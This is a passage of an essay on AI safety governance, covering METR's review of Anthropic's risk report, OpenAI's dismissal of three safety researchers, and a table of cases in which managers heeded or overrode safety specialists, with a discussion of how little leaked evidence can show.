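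That understatement could reflect an honest difference of judgement or an incentive. Anthropic's policy attaches extra duties to a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so estimating slower progress keeps the company below the threshold for longer. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but it is also convenient for a company whose report METR was criticising. METR has an interest in showing that outside review finds problems, but it agreed that the risk was low, which an evaluator looking for a dramatic result probably wouldn't have done.

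The people who approved this report don't seem to have lacked technical training. They could follow every argument in it, but they were judging their own company's models, and an outside reader with access to the same material found the evidence thin. METR's reviews came out about two to three months after the report, too late to influence its approval. The case doesn't show that a less technical approver would have done better. A manager who couldn't follow the report would probably have approved it too, and would have understood its flaws less well.

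### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* also quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

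The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers the company's response to that concern.

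Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between them. A company can use a confidentiality rule to protect legitimate secrets, which a safety researcher should not pass on even to an evaluator the company has invited in, or to act against people who have become inconvenient. Both uses look much the same from outside. Nobody has reported that any of the three refused to approve a waiver, so their case differs from that of OceanGate's director of engineering, who testified that he lost his job for refusing to approve dives.

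The dismissals matter for waivers under either account, because other employees act on what they believe happened. A test lead who thinks three colleagues lost their jobs over safety will be more careful about what they put in emails. Even one who accepts OpenAI's explanation may not know how much they can safely tell an outside evaluator. That uncertainty also weakens the evaluators, who often depend on staff to tell them which test is running late. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of what researchers may tell evaluators without asking first.

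David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned at about the same time and criticised the company under his own name. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge. He considered staying to argue for change but thought this was next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. This is one person's judgement, though he knew the company's safety reports well and gave up his job to say it.

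### How much a few leaks can show

The cases rest on very different kinds of evidence, and few of them identify the person who decided.

| Case | Who knew the hazard | Who decided | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | The joint safety board | Someone at Microsoft | A former employee, then Microsoft's admission |
| Claimed exemption, 2023 | The joint safety board | Murati, who sent the model for review | Sworn testimony and workplace messages |
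| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI's leaders | Anonymous employees |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers, in part | Not named | OpenAI |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two employees | Executives, not named | Anonymous employees and emails |
| Training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI's testers and other experts | Not named | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Not named | OpenAI and press reports |
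| Anthropic's risk report, 2026 | Anthropic's experts and METR | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | METR's reviews, with redactions |

Most of the bad decisions became public through leaks, a lawsuit or an incident, and most of the cautious ones through company announcements. Reporters and accident investigators look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong, and companies have an incentive to publicise a pause. Undramatic decisions are therefore missing from both groups, such as a launch delayed by four days so that a test could finish, or an objection that an executive dismissed and that turned out to be wrong.

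This makes it impossible to estimate how often managers override specialists. Suppose four overrides have become public. The total would be about eight if half of all overrides become public, and about 80 if one in 20 does. The known cases don't help to choose between those figures, and nobody outside the companies knows in how many disputes the specialist got the full test.

These cases don't show which companies handle safety best. OpenAI appears most often, but that may be partly because a trial about its leadership, several prominent departures and heavy press coverage made its disputes more visible. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified at the trial, agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. This section includes no comparable dispute at xAI, perhaps because none has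 leaked.

The cases show that a model can reach users before the board that should review it has seen it. They also show that favourable user data can outweigh testers' unease even when the testers are right, as OpenAI admits, and that a company can stop an expensive training run because of a danger it can't rule out. One confirmed example is enough to show that each of these can happen, and a policy should allow for them even if they are rare.

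The eight cases are much weaker evidence on who should sign off. No specialist had the final say in any of them, so there is no record of how the testers, the two employees or the Safety Advisory Group would have used it. Technically trained executives also can't be compared with untrained ones while the companies say only that "we" decided. OpenAI could make its next pause more informative by publishing who ordered it, who advised against it and what evidence each had seen.
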